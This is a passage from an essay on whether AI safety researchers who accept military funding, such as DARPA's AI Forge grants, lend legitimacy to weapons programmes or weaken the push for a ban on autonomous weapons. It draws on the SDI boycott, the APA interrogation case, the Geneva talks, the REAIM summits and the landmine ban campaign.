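Ionson's conduct is better evidence. He announced that Caltech, MIT and Stanford belonged to consortiums working on major SDI projects, which angered all three universities' presidents. According to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO* (1988), they replied that the consortiums consisted of individual researchers under contract, or of semi-autonomous centres such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A few professors had accepted contracts, and an official had presented this as the participation of three famous universities. People who worry about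 the list of institutions on AI Forge's website have a similar concern.

Ionson's superior, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the whole of SDI, was more direct. He said in 1986 that opponents were signing up scientists and that this was having "a lot of impact". He added that many of these scientists were people he "would like very much to have in favor of what we're doing", which refers to their support rather than their labour.

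SDI also needed only a small share of its budget to get the universities' names. By 1988 Ionson's branch had a budget of $108 million, 3 per cent of SDI's total funds. It paid for about 550 contracts, roughly half of them in universities.

Ionson also made the funding easy to accept. All of it came from budget category 6.3, which covers the development of military hardware. He told Becker that this was just "where there was a lot of money" and that researchers could publish as freely as under 6.1, the category for basic research. Researchers on AICRAFT have a better assurance of that freedom because it is a real 6.1 project.

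### The pledge

David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, began a campaign against SDI grants at Cornell in May 1985. They wrote in their petition that SDI's "political acceptance" depended crucially on scientists taking part, as Physics Today reported that July. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, were also collecting signatures, and the petitions soon merged.

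The pledge, which the American Physical Society has reprinted in part, calls SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". Signatories promised neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. One of their reasons was that researchers who joined would lend their institution's name to a scientifically dubious programme and "give legitimacy to this program" while SDI was seeking the involvement of prestigious institutions to gain support in Congress.

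The physicists made the legitimization argument unusually precisely. They named Congress as the audience, said the sponsor would benefit from the standing of famous universities, and explained why this mattered at that moment. Most critics of military AI are much vaguer about whom a researcher's name is supposed to persuade.

By May 1986 more than 6,500 people had signed, including 3,700 university faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top twenty physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The total later passed 7,000 in the United States and 12,000 worldwide.

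The pledge's signers may not all have cared about reputation. Many thought the shield could never work, or that trying to build it would speed up the arms race. Eight computer scientists at Berkeley, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, signed their own version of the pledge. The text, preserved as *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, repeats several of the pledge's phrases but omits the argument about legitimacy.

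Two people who had worked on missile defence said that taking part could lend credibility to optimistic claims about it. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. He argued that scientists who worked on SDI allowed others to count them among those who believed it could succeed. Roy Woodruff, who managed research on X-ray lasers at the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the research worth doing. He left his post that October because two colleagues, Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, were giving Reagan and other leaders what he considered far too optimistic accounts of it. By staying, he said, he lent his "personal technical credibility" to their statements.

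Woodruff is the closer parallel to a safety researcher. He had no objection to the weapon, and his own work was apparently sound, yet his position made other people's claims more credible. A researcher who tests a targeting system honestly could likewise lend credibility to an official who exaggerates the results. Woodruff said that after he left that position, the laboratory demoted him to an entry-level job with no visible assignments.

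### Could a disclaimer have been enough?

Cornell let researchers apply for money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) but required them to state that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. MIT's provost, Francis Low, similarly said that professors were free to choose their research and that accepting SDI grants implied no position on SDI.

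David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, argued that "no set of disclaimers can neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement," because every application would show Congress that scientists were interested. He was probably right about applications, since an official can always report how many have come in. But a ban on publicity would have made it harder for Ionson to claim three universities as his partners. Universities that take AI Forge grants could ask for the same ban and would lose little by asking.

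Outsiders also can't tell from a disclaimer why someone accepted military money. King (1988), a biologist at MIT, describes how his department was asked to apply for Navy money for a new teaching programme. A majority voted against it. At a second meeting, the chairman reported that the administration would look unfavourably on a refusal, which would affect the next year's budget, and the faculty voted in favour. King argues that military money for biology provides a "veneer of respectability" for more destructive projects. If so, the Navy could have gained that respectability from faculty who had recently opposed the application.

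Some scientists who disliked or doubted SDI still objected to organized refusal. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution in pressing colleagues to turn down its money. Ionson complained that graduate students were being encouraged to take their names off proposals. The University of Michigan's regents passed a resolution encouraging scholars who wanted to do SDI research to pursue it. Gordon Kane, a physicist there, called the resolution "an unusually political statement", according to The Michigan Daily.

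The physicist Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate, refused to sign a separate statement against SDI because he thought it would be dishonest to use his credentials to take a position on a research programme he had not studied. That is a respectable reason, but it applies equally to scientists who would lend their credentials to a programme by joining it without having studied it.

### What the boycott changed

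The boycott didn't deprive SDI of workers. A spokesman for its office said that the branch dealing with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. Ionson said that the pledge would have no impact, because most of the signatories worked in irrelevant fields. He had wanted the most brilliant minds in the country. Steve Nadis reports in *After the Boycott*, from the same issue of Science for the People as King's article, that Ionson later said two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one.

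Reputation was harder to replace. Scientists who favoured SDI formed their own group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, and about 100 of them publicly supported the programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* (1986). The pledge had nearly 7,000 signatures by then. The comparison is rough, because many people who worked on SDI would have had no reason to join a committee. In the replaceability formula, r_w was probably high for most of the physicists who refused, while r_n was low for the best known. SDI still had some famous names attached to it. A letter in MIT's student newspaper said that SDI made up about a quarter of the research at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs.

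Kogut hoped that slowing the programme would give Congress time to think again. Congress did cut the administration's request for the 1987 financial year, providing $3.5 billion. Physics Today (1987) puts the request at $5.35 billion, while Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, puts it at $4.8 billion. SDI therefore got at least a quarter less than the administration wanted, but still more than three times what the government had spent on such research in 1983.

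Kogut claims in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the scientists' campaign convinced many members of Congress. As an organizer, Kogut would be expected to think so, and the campaign's effect can't be separated from that of other events at the time. In October 1986 a poll of members of the National Academy of Sciences in relevant fields found that 98 per cent thought SDI could not effectively defend the population. Two senators published a critical report based on interviews with more than 60 SDI researchers. In April 1987 the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least ten years of research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could work. Scribner attributes the reluctance in Congress to SDI's declining technical credibility, and all of these may have contributed to that decline.

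When Nadis asked people in Washington about the boycott, an SDI spokesman insisted there had been "absolutely no impact". A congressional aide could not say how much of the fall in support was due to the boycott, but said "it all adds up". Although Nadis sympathized with the boycotters, he concluded that the boycott's effect was difficult, perhaps impossible, to measure.

Another aide told him that some scientists had refused to work on SDI while others worked on it but said they were very concerned, and that both groups had given Congress the sense that something was wrong. More than 2,000 scientists and engineers from government and industrial laboratories, many of which were deeply involved in SDI, had signed a letter expressing similar concern. They kept working, but by signing they made it difficult for anyone to present their participation as approval. A safety researcher at DARPA could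 do the same if the contract allows public criticism.

Physicists' opposition to SDI impressed the public less than it did Congress. In early 1986 a polling firm interviewed 549 randomly chosen physicists and found that they opposed SDI by nearly two to one. Physics Today (1986) compared this with public polls in which a slight majority thought Star Wars was a good idea, though most people may never have heard what physicists thought. The physicists supported basic laboratory research on missile defence by an even larger margin, so the pledge was stricter than the typical physicist would have demanded.

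Slayton's *Discursive Choices* (2007) focuses on how the scientists in the boycott argued. Slayton describes them as crossing the boundary between science and politics. She argues that they challenged the relationship between universities and the military while presenting themselves in ways that suited existing institutions. This helps explain why the pledge carried weight. Its authors wrote "as working scientists and engineers", and so drew on the same authority that their participation would have given SDI.

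### Psychologists and interrogation

American psychologists faced a similar question twenty years later, and their professional body at first favoured taking part. In 2005, after reports that psychologists were helping interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, the American Psychological Association (APA) appointed a task force on ethics and national security. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the armed forces or intelligence agencies. The task force decided that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators and would help keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective. It forbade them to take part in torture.

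The argument for this, much like the one AE Studio makes about alignment, was that the government was going to interrogate prisoners anyway, and a trained observer might notice when an interrogator was becoming abusive.

Government lawyers had meanwhile used the involvement of psychologists to argue that the CIA's harsh interrogation methods were legal. Under American law, whether an act is torture depends partly on whether the person committing it intends to cause severe pain or suffering. The Justice Department approved the methods in secret memos of 2002 and 2005. Its lawyers cited the CIA's consultations with psychologists, and later the monitoring of interrogations by medical and psychological staff, as reasons to believe that the interrogators did not intend severe suffering and were unlikely to cause it.

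The lawyers finished these memos before the APA's task force met in June 2005, though the memos are sometimes confused with the APA's decision. The lawyers relied on the involvement of particular people who were advising or watching, and very little on the profession's reputation. The memos show that officials will use an expert's presence as a justification, perhaps without the expert knowing.

In 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer whom the American Psychological Association (APA) had hired to investigate, reported that some APA officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the association's ethical guidance from restricting interrogators more than the Pentagon's own rules did. He concluded that the APA officials mainly wanted to please the Pentagon, which employs many psychologists. Several of the people he criticized rejected his account and sued for defamation.

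That August the APA's governing council voted, with one member against, to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. At the end of the year the New York Times reported that the military had withdrawn psychologists from much of their work with detainees at Guantánamo. In this case the profession's refusal changed what the military did, although the worst interrogations had ended long before.

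AI safety researchers resemble the psychologists in some respects. They may believe that their presence restrains people who would otherwise do worse, and their sponsor can point to them as a safeguard. The sponsor also funds a lot of work in their field, which gives professional bodies a reason to accommodate it. Hoffman's findings are a warning to any conference or society that writes rules for military AI with the Pentagon's help.

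The differences are large, though. A psychologist at Guantánamo advised on the treatment of an identifiable prisoner, under a professional code that commits psychologists to avoiding harm. A safety researcher usually works on a method long before anyone uses it, and may never learn where it was used. Psychologists also need licences, and the APA could ban an entire kind of work in a single vote. AI safety has no equivalent body, so nobody can withdraw the field's approval on behalf of its members.

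The memos suggest a more serious danger than researchers appearing in a press release. After a strike on the wrong building, a commander's lawyers might argue that he had taken reasonable care because safety specialists had evaluated the software. That argument could be fair if the specialists had tested the software for that use. If they had tested something more general, their work would still help shield the commander from blame, even though it had not protected the people in the building.

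### Expertise for deciding and expertise for display

In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of how governments use research on immigration, the political scientist Christina Boswell distinguishes three uses of research. Officials sometimes use it to decide what to do. Sometimes they use it to legitimize their organization, because having experts makes it look competent. They may also use it to support a position they have already taken.

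Officials who need research to make a decision care about its content and change their plans when it surprises them. An organization that wants legitimacy needs others to know that it has researchers, and may hardly read what they write. Boswell expects this to be more common in organizations that outsiders can't easily judge by their results. SDI was an extreme case, because only a nuclear war could have tested a shield against thousands of missiles. An AI weapon is easier to test, but if the results are secret, outsiders can't easily judge it either.

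The Justice Department's use of psychologists fits her last category, because the lawyers were defending methods that officials already wanted to use. Ionson is harder to place. He seems to have cared sincerely about new technology, and when he left the Pentagon he started a company to sell it. He could have wanted both the universities' ideas and their prestige. Since officials can have both motives, the military may want a researcher's reputation even if it also needs her results.

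Boswell's distinction is most useful to a researcher already inside a programme, because she can see whether anyone asks about her negative results. If only the press office asks her questions, she is probably there for her reputation rather than her findings.

### Do audiences respond?

Experiments could test whether researchers' reputations make people more accepting of military programmes, but the best-known ones on autonomous weapons vary other things. Michael Horowitz, in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), found that Americans' opposition depended on the circumstances. They were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

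*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, deals more directly with safety. In an experiment with a large sample of Americans, they found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on how likely people thought these weapons were to make mistakes, compared with human-operated weapons. The effect of worries about human dignity was less clear.

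Neither experiment tested whether people accept a military programme more readily when told that a respected researcher has joined it. But the results make one part of the critics' case more plausible. If people accept a weapon more readily when they think it makes fewer mistakes, and if they take a safety researcher's involvement as a sign that it does, the researcher will make the weapon more acceptable, though the second condition is still a guess.

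A survey experiment could test quite cheaply whether a researcher's reputation increases support for a military programme. All participants would read the same account of an AI drone programme. One group would also learn that engineers had tested the drone, and another that a well-known AI safety researcher had led the same tests. Any difference in support between those two groups would be due to who led the tests, because the tests would be identical. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group.

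Even a clear result about the public would not settle the question, because the public rarely decides whether a programme survives. The physicists were worried about Congress, whose members and staff have advisers, party loyalties and defence plants in their districts. A famous researcher's name might influence them more than it influences the public, since some of them will have heard of the researcher, or it might hardly influence them at all.

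### What researchers themselves thought

The claim about normalization concerns researchers' own attitudes, which two surveys measured in 2019. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 20 per cent strongly opposed work on military surveillance and 6 per cent work on military logistics.

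The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry at about the same time. More than three-quarters were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. The two results are compatible because CSET asked about Pentagon work in general, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about its most controversial form. CSET's sample was also small, and people who disliked the subject may have been less likely to reply.

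Both surveys are out of date, having come before ChatGPT, the mass use of drones in Ukraine and most large AI companies' work with the Pentagon. Each also measured opinion only once. To show that military work had become normal, someone would have to ask similar people the same questions again and find that the 58 per cent had fallen. Even then, the cause would be unclear, since the invasion of Ukraine probably changed more minds than any colleague's military grant.

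The two surveys suggest that researchers' reputations mattered most in weapons work. If a researcher's decision to join a project is informative only when many others refuse, the few who took on weapons work lent it more respectability than they could have lent to logistics software, which hardly anyone objected to. Safety research for the military falls somewhere between the two, but neither survey asked about it.

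### A sponsor that no longer talks about responsibility

The Pentagon of 2026 doesn't act as if it is eager for safety researchers' approval. In 2020 it adopted ethical principles for AI, based on the advice of its Defense Innovation Board. But its strategy of January 2026 puts speed ahead of alignment, and in it the Secretary of War discusses "responsible AI" under a heading that replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". A month later the department fell out with Anthropic, the large AI company that has most emphasized its concern for safety.

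All of this counts against the claim that the Pentagon needs safety researchers for their reputations. Ethics-washing requires a sponsor who wants to look ethical. If the people the Secretary hopes to impress see caution as weakness, a famous safety researcher may be of no use to him, or even a slight embarrassment. The exchange of credibility has also partly reversed since Ionson's day, when SDI wanted prestige from the universities. DARPA now offers some to AI companies.

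But the strategy is only one document, written mostly for the department's own staff and contractors. DARPA, which announced AI Forge five months later, needs researchers to apply, and many of those Zhang and colleagues surveyed would not respond well to a speech about utopian idealism. They may respond better to seeing colleagues they admire take part, whatever the Secretary thinks of those colleagues.

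DARPA may simply want the research. Its fifteen challenges are detailed and difficult, and it wouldn't need such a list just to attract well-known researchers. Boswell's test can't be applied yet, because AI Forge has no results for officials to use or ignore.

Researchers' reputations also help a programme more when its political support is insecure. SDI needed billions of dollars every year from a doubtful Congress, and its director admitted that he minded losing the scientists. The Pentagon now needs such help less, as long as it can count on the White House. That could change after an accident, or under a Congress that wanted to restrict AI targeting. Officials would then have more reason to mention the safety researchers who had worked with them, including some who had taken a grant years earlier and moved on.

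## Does work on responsible use weaken the push for a ban?

The physicists of 1985 worried about Congress, which decides whether an American weapons programme gets funded. Campaigners for a ban worry about a different audience, because foreign ministries decide whether to negotiate one. They fear that governments, and the voters who press them, will settle for voluntary principles because respected experts endorse those principles.

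The claim is that experts make responsible-use frameworks credible, and that these frameworks then satisfy demand that would otherwise support a binding ban. For example, a foreign minister might have money for only one large conference on military AI and be inclined to host treaty negotiations. If her advisers tell her that leading safety researchers are already helping armed forces use AI responsibly, she might host a summit on responsible use instead. If the negotiations would have produced a treaty, the researchers would have helped prevent it, even if all of them favoured a ban.

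Critics who say that voluntary principles reduce support for a ban often make a weaker complaint too, that the principles don't go far enough. The weaker complaint can be true even if support hasn't fallen, because a limited framework may leave demand for a treaty unchanged, or increase it by disappointing people. To show that a framework displaced support for a ban, a critic has to find people whose support fell because of it, and show that their support could have changed the outcome. To blame safety researchers, the critic also has to show that the framework would have persuaded fewer people without them.

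### The talks in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties can add a protocol on a new kind of weapon, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Objectors have used that power for years. In November 2018 the parties agreed to continue talks on autonomous weapons the next year, but with less time and no clear objective. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018) blames a few states for this, including the United States and Russia.

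The parties hold a larger review conference every five years. At the 2021 conference, most wanted to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) says that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. Delegates instead gave a group of government experts ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". According to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, experts saw no mandate in this for substantive work on binding law. The United States proposed spending two years considering a voluntary code of conduct, but few other states liked the idea.

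In 2023 the parties gave the experts a mandate until 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) claims that such a long mandate was meant to hold back work in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. This is a guess about motives, but it describes a kind of displacement that doesn't require a responsible-use framework, because a government under pressure to agree to a treaty can point to the talks about one.

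By the time the experts finished in September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes parts of the experts' report, including its statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the report lost references to the design and development of weapons and a mention of ethics.

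At the review conference that November, the parties could have turned this text into a mandate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland had called for strict terms. Their plan was for a group of experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and then deliver a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

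They got much less. After a week of talks, delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not promise that it would bind anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will develop an instrument and then recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted a binding instrument was still possible. In 2021 the parties had agreed to elaborate only "possible measures", so agreeing to develop an "instrument" is some progress, though not much for five years.

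RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, also drawing on the Guardian, gives the most detail on who resisted. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately stalled, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States still didn't want binding rules, and neither did South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Britain. The article also lists France and Germany in this group, although both belonged to the coalition of 50. They may have wanted negotiations but not a binding result.

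### The voluntary alternative

While the Geneva talks dragged on, some governments started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China supported a short call to action. The US State Department also launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy there. States that endorse the declaration say they will review new weapons for legality, test their systems, train the staff who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of this is legally binding. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not.

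About sixty countries supported the "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only about a third of the countries present endorsed the closing document, and the United States joined China in declining. Over three years, the two largest military powers both withdrew their support for the voluntary alternative to a ban.

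The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two summits, also took military AI to the General Assembly, which had passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The positions of the two main objectors developed over three votes, the first two in the First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament, and the last in the Assembly itself.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Did the US vote against? | Did Russia vote against? |
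|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Committee, 2024 | Military AI in general | 165 | 2 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Assembly, 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

In the 2023 resolution, states asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons and report on them. Russia's delegate complained that the resolution would undermine the Geneva talks, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2024 text covered military AI more broadly. It called for voluntary cooperation and a report focused on areas other than autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

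In the 2025 text, states agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, a minimal commitment. The United States still voted against the text, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In October 2026 the First Committee went further and called for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the laws of war, counts 163 states supporting that call.

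A government that used responsible-use principles to avoid a treaty would want to keep supporting those principles. American policy fits that description from 2021, when the United States proposed a code of conduct, until about 2024, but much less well afterwards. Under the administration whose January 2026 strategy put speed ahead of alignment, the United States has opposed a treaty without supporting the principles as an alternative.

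### What campaigners object to

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, has criticized the summits from the start. Before the Seoul meeting, it pointed out that companies with an interest in selling military AI would be exhibiting it there. It responded to the summit's slogan, about responsible AI for a safer tomorrow, by asking "safer for whom?" It also said that governments had to decide whether current practice was acceptable before they could define responsible use. Its main example was Israel's use in Gaza of a system that recommended people as targets.

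Ochigame objects that the Pentagon's ethical principles leave out prohibition, and the same objection applies to the summits. Under their agenda, a delegate who thinks no army should let software propose human targets can raise that view only as a demand that the software propose them more carefully.

The campaign comes closest to alleging displacement in the same article, Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), which warns that states "should not get distracted" by such initiatives when they could be mandating treaty negotiations. It doesn't name a state that was distracted. Ahead of the Spanish summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for "laws – not guidelines" and complained that nobody could enforce the guidelines it expected. Here the campaign argues only that guidelines are insufficient, and a defender of the summits could agree.

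Human Rights Watch made a different argument in 2021, saying that voluntary measures would pave the way for armed forces to develop and use autonomous weapons widely. On this view, a framework does harm by seeming to permit the weapons, whatever happens to the treaty. Bonnie Docherty, a weapons adviser to Human Rights Watch who teaches at Harvard Law School, is mainly concerned about delay. RBC-Ukraine reports that in November 2026 she rejected an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate, and noted that states can negotiate a whole treaty in fifteen months.

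Other legal scholars think that practice and gradual norms would restrain these weapons better than a ban. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban wouldn't work because weapons become autonomous in small steps, so lawyers would struggle to say which ones were forbidden. They added that a ban might prevent improvements that spare civilians. They wanted the United States to develop standards within its own armed forces and spread them among its allies. On this view, nothing valuable is lost if a responsible-use framework takes the place of a ban.

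Supporters of the summits who also want a treaty answer more simply that the summits and the treaty deal with different things. Software that recommends targets to a commander isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the system used in Gaza. That system at least comes up in responsible-use talks. The Netherlands has worked on both efforts. It hosted the first summit, and its disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the expert group in Geneva. In March 2026 he said that progress on a framework to prohibit and restrict autonomous weapons was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026).

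Britain is a harder case for them. It co-hosted the Seoul summit, but when 42 states declared that the draft rules were ready for negotiation, it did not join the declaration. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, criticises the gap between high-level rhetoric and what British diplomats do. One would expect Britain to stay out if work on responsible use had displaced support for a treaty, but also if its government had never wanted one.

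Some defenders hope that a voluntary promise will make a government more willing to accept a rule later. Nuclear weapons are one discouraging case. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, yet in 2025 all three voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. They may have objected to other parts of the text, such as its references to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

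### Experiments on modest substitutes

Researchers have tested displacement directly in environmental policy, where it is easier to offer people a modest measure and see whether they still want a strict one.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz report experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary programmes in which companies promise to limit their environmental damage. Modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

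In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein report six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. They tested whether a modest measure, giving households green electricity unless they opted out, would reduce support for a strict one, a tax on carbon emissions. Introducing the modest measure, or nudge, did reduce support for the tax. Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they played down the cost of the tax and disclosed how little the nudge would achieve, the effect disappeared, and people liked the nudge as much as before.

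These results make the displacement claim more credible. Wagner's charge that ethics serves as an escape from regulation rested on a few examples, whereas in these experiments participants' support for strict rules fell because the experimenters had offered them something milder. The effect also appeared among activists and policymakers, so expertise and commitment don't seem to protect people from it completely. A responsible-use framework is modest and voluntary, much like the companies' programmes.

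The detail about every company joining also seems likely to apply to weapons. A framework that all the major military powers had signed would look like a solution. The Spanish document, without the United States or China, looks like a list of good intentions from countries that weren't the main worry. If the pattern holds, the summits were more able to reduce demand for a ban in 2023, when both countries supported them, than they have been since.

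Other parts of the comparison with a carbon tax are weaker. Consumers pay a carbon tax, so they have a selfish reason to prefer a nudge. Most citizens would barely notice a ban on autonomous weapons, so they may be less tempted to settle for a milder measure. The burden of a ban would fall on defence ministries, so a milder measure should appeal most to them. People also fear that enemies will cheat on an arms treaty, which gives them a reason to oppose a ban whether or not a milder measure exists.

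The experiments also measured what people favoured shortly after reading about a policy, whereas a treaty takes years to negotiate. That gives campaigners plenty of time to explain that a framework doesn't bind anyone. Stop Killer Robots doesn't appear to have eased its campaign after three summits.

For the argument about reputation, the largest gap is that these experiments tested the milder measure itself, not the effect of who endorsed it. They don't show whether a nudge designed by famous scientists displaces more support than the same nudge from an unknown official. A survey experiment like the one suggested for the drone programme could test this by varying who is named as a framework's author and then asking respondents about a ban.

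### Whose support could have changed the outcome?

The Geneva conference decides by consensus, so it's hard to blame displacement for its failure to give a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Seventy of the 128 parties wanted negotiations by September 2026. Even if another 57 would have joined them without responsible-use frameworks, the one remaining party could still have blocked a mandate, and Russia evidently would have. The lost support of a small or medium-sized country therefore can't explain the outcome.

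The timing also doesn't fit the claim that work on responsible use weakens the push for a ban. The United States and Russia were obstructing the talks in 2018, more than four years before the first summit and the Political Declaration. After those began, demand for a treaty grew, whereas the claim would lead one to look first for a fall. Human Rights Watch listed 40 countries in favour of new law in 2021 and 76 in favour of negotiations in 2026. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, and demand might have grown faster without the summits.

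Great-power opposition is enough to explain the failure in Geneva, and the powers had their own reasons for it, since they are developing these weapons and want fewer restrictions. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States would largely leave each state to impose its own controls, in line with the existing laws of war. The American government did not need safety researchers to arrive at that position, and it held much the same view before many people had heard of AI safety. The other countries that build AI weapons also found it convenient that someone else was objecting.

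Displacement could have mattered more outside Geneva, where states that want a treaty don't have to wait for Russia. They can negotiate one among themselves, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch suggested this in 2021. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that if some states wouldn't join, "those that still value international law must undertake it nevertheless". After the November conference, Nakamitsu urged countries to begin work as early as the following Monday.

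With 163 votes in committee, such a process seems to have enough support. But somebody has to lead it, which means finding the money, annoying Washington and accepting that the countries with the most autonomous weapons may never sign. For a middle-sized European government, hosting a summit on responsible use is a much more comfortable way to show concern. If the summits have hurt the campaign, it is probably by giving governments that might have led a treaty something else to lead. One European diplomat told the Guardian that the political will to regulate these weapons hadn't matched the urgency. That could be because the summits drew effort away from a treaty, but it fits equally well with governments simply not caring enough.

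A historian with access to the records could investigate this by looking for documents in which officials weighed a treaty process against a summit, or advised a minister that the summit had made the treaty less pressing. Checking whether the states that endorsed each framework later backed negotiations would help less, because America's allies are more likely to sign American declarations and have other reasons to be cautious about a treaty that America opposes.

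### The generals who opposed landmines

Military standing has also helped a campaign for a ban. In April 1996 fifteen retired American officers signed an open letter to President Clinton calling for a ban on anti-personnel landmines. It ran as a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. The signers included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They argued that a ban would be militarily responsible as well as humane.

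The letter was useful because opponents of the ban argued that armies needed mines. Humanitarian groups could describe what mines did to farmers and children, but they lacked Schwarzkopf's authority to say whether an army could manage without them. Legislators could now support the campaign without looking naive about war.

Many campaigners see the diplomacy that followed as the model for autonomous weapons. A month after the letter appeared, the parties to the same Geneva convention finished reviewing its landmine rules. Because they needed consensus, they could again agree only to restrict the weapon. That October, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the convention. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty.

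The United States did not join the ban because Clinton's administration wanted an exception for the mines defending South Korea and didn't get one. The generals therefore failed to persuade the government they had addressed. Their letter may have helped to make the ban respectable elsewhere, but Canadian diplomacy, the Red Cross and a very large campaign also pushed for it, and it is impossible to say how much the generals contributed.

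Military opinion doesn't always favour an existing ban, either. In 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Swissinfo lists several countries' withdrawal from the treaty among recent setbacks for such agreements.

Even so, the case shows that people who work for an armed force can still oppose a weapon, and that their work can give them the standing to do so. People listened to the officers because they had spent their careers in an army that used mines. A safety researcher who had tested targeting software for the Pentagon, and then said that no test could make it fit for use without a person in charge, might have similar authority.

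Most researchers who work with militaries, however, are in a weaker position to speak out than the signatories were. The signatories had commanded large forces, while a researcher with a two-week pilot project would have little experience. The signatories had also retired, so they no longer depended on the Pentagon for promotion or pay. A researcher who hopes for another grant has more to lose, and one with a security clearance may not be free to describe what she saw.

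### The frameworks and the researchers

Governments wrote the Political Declaration and organized the summits. If these displaced any demand for a treaty, most of the responsibility lies with the officials who offered them as an alternative and the states that settled for them. A safety researcher is responsible at most for the credibility her name added, which for many researchers must be close to nothing. Someone who studies interpretability on a DARPA grant has no part in a REAIM summit. Her work could affect the push for a treaty only if an official cited it as a reason not to have one.

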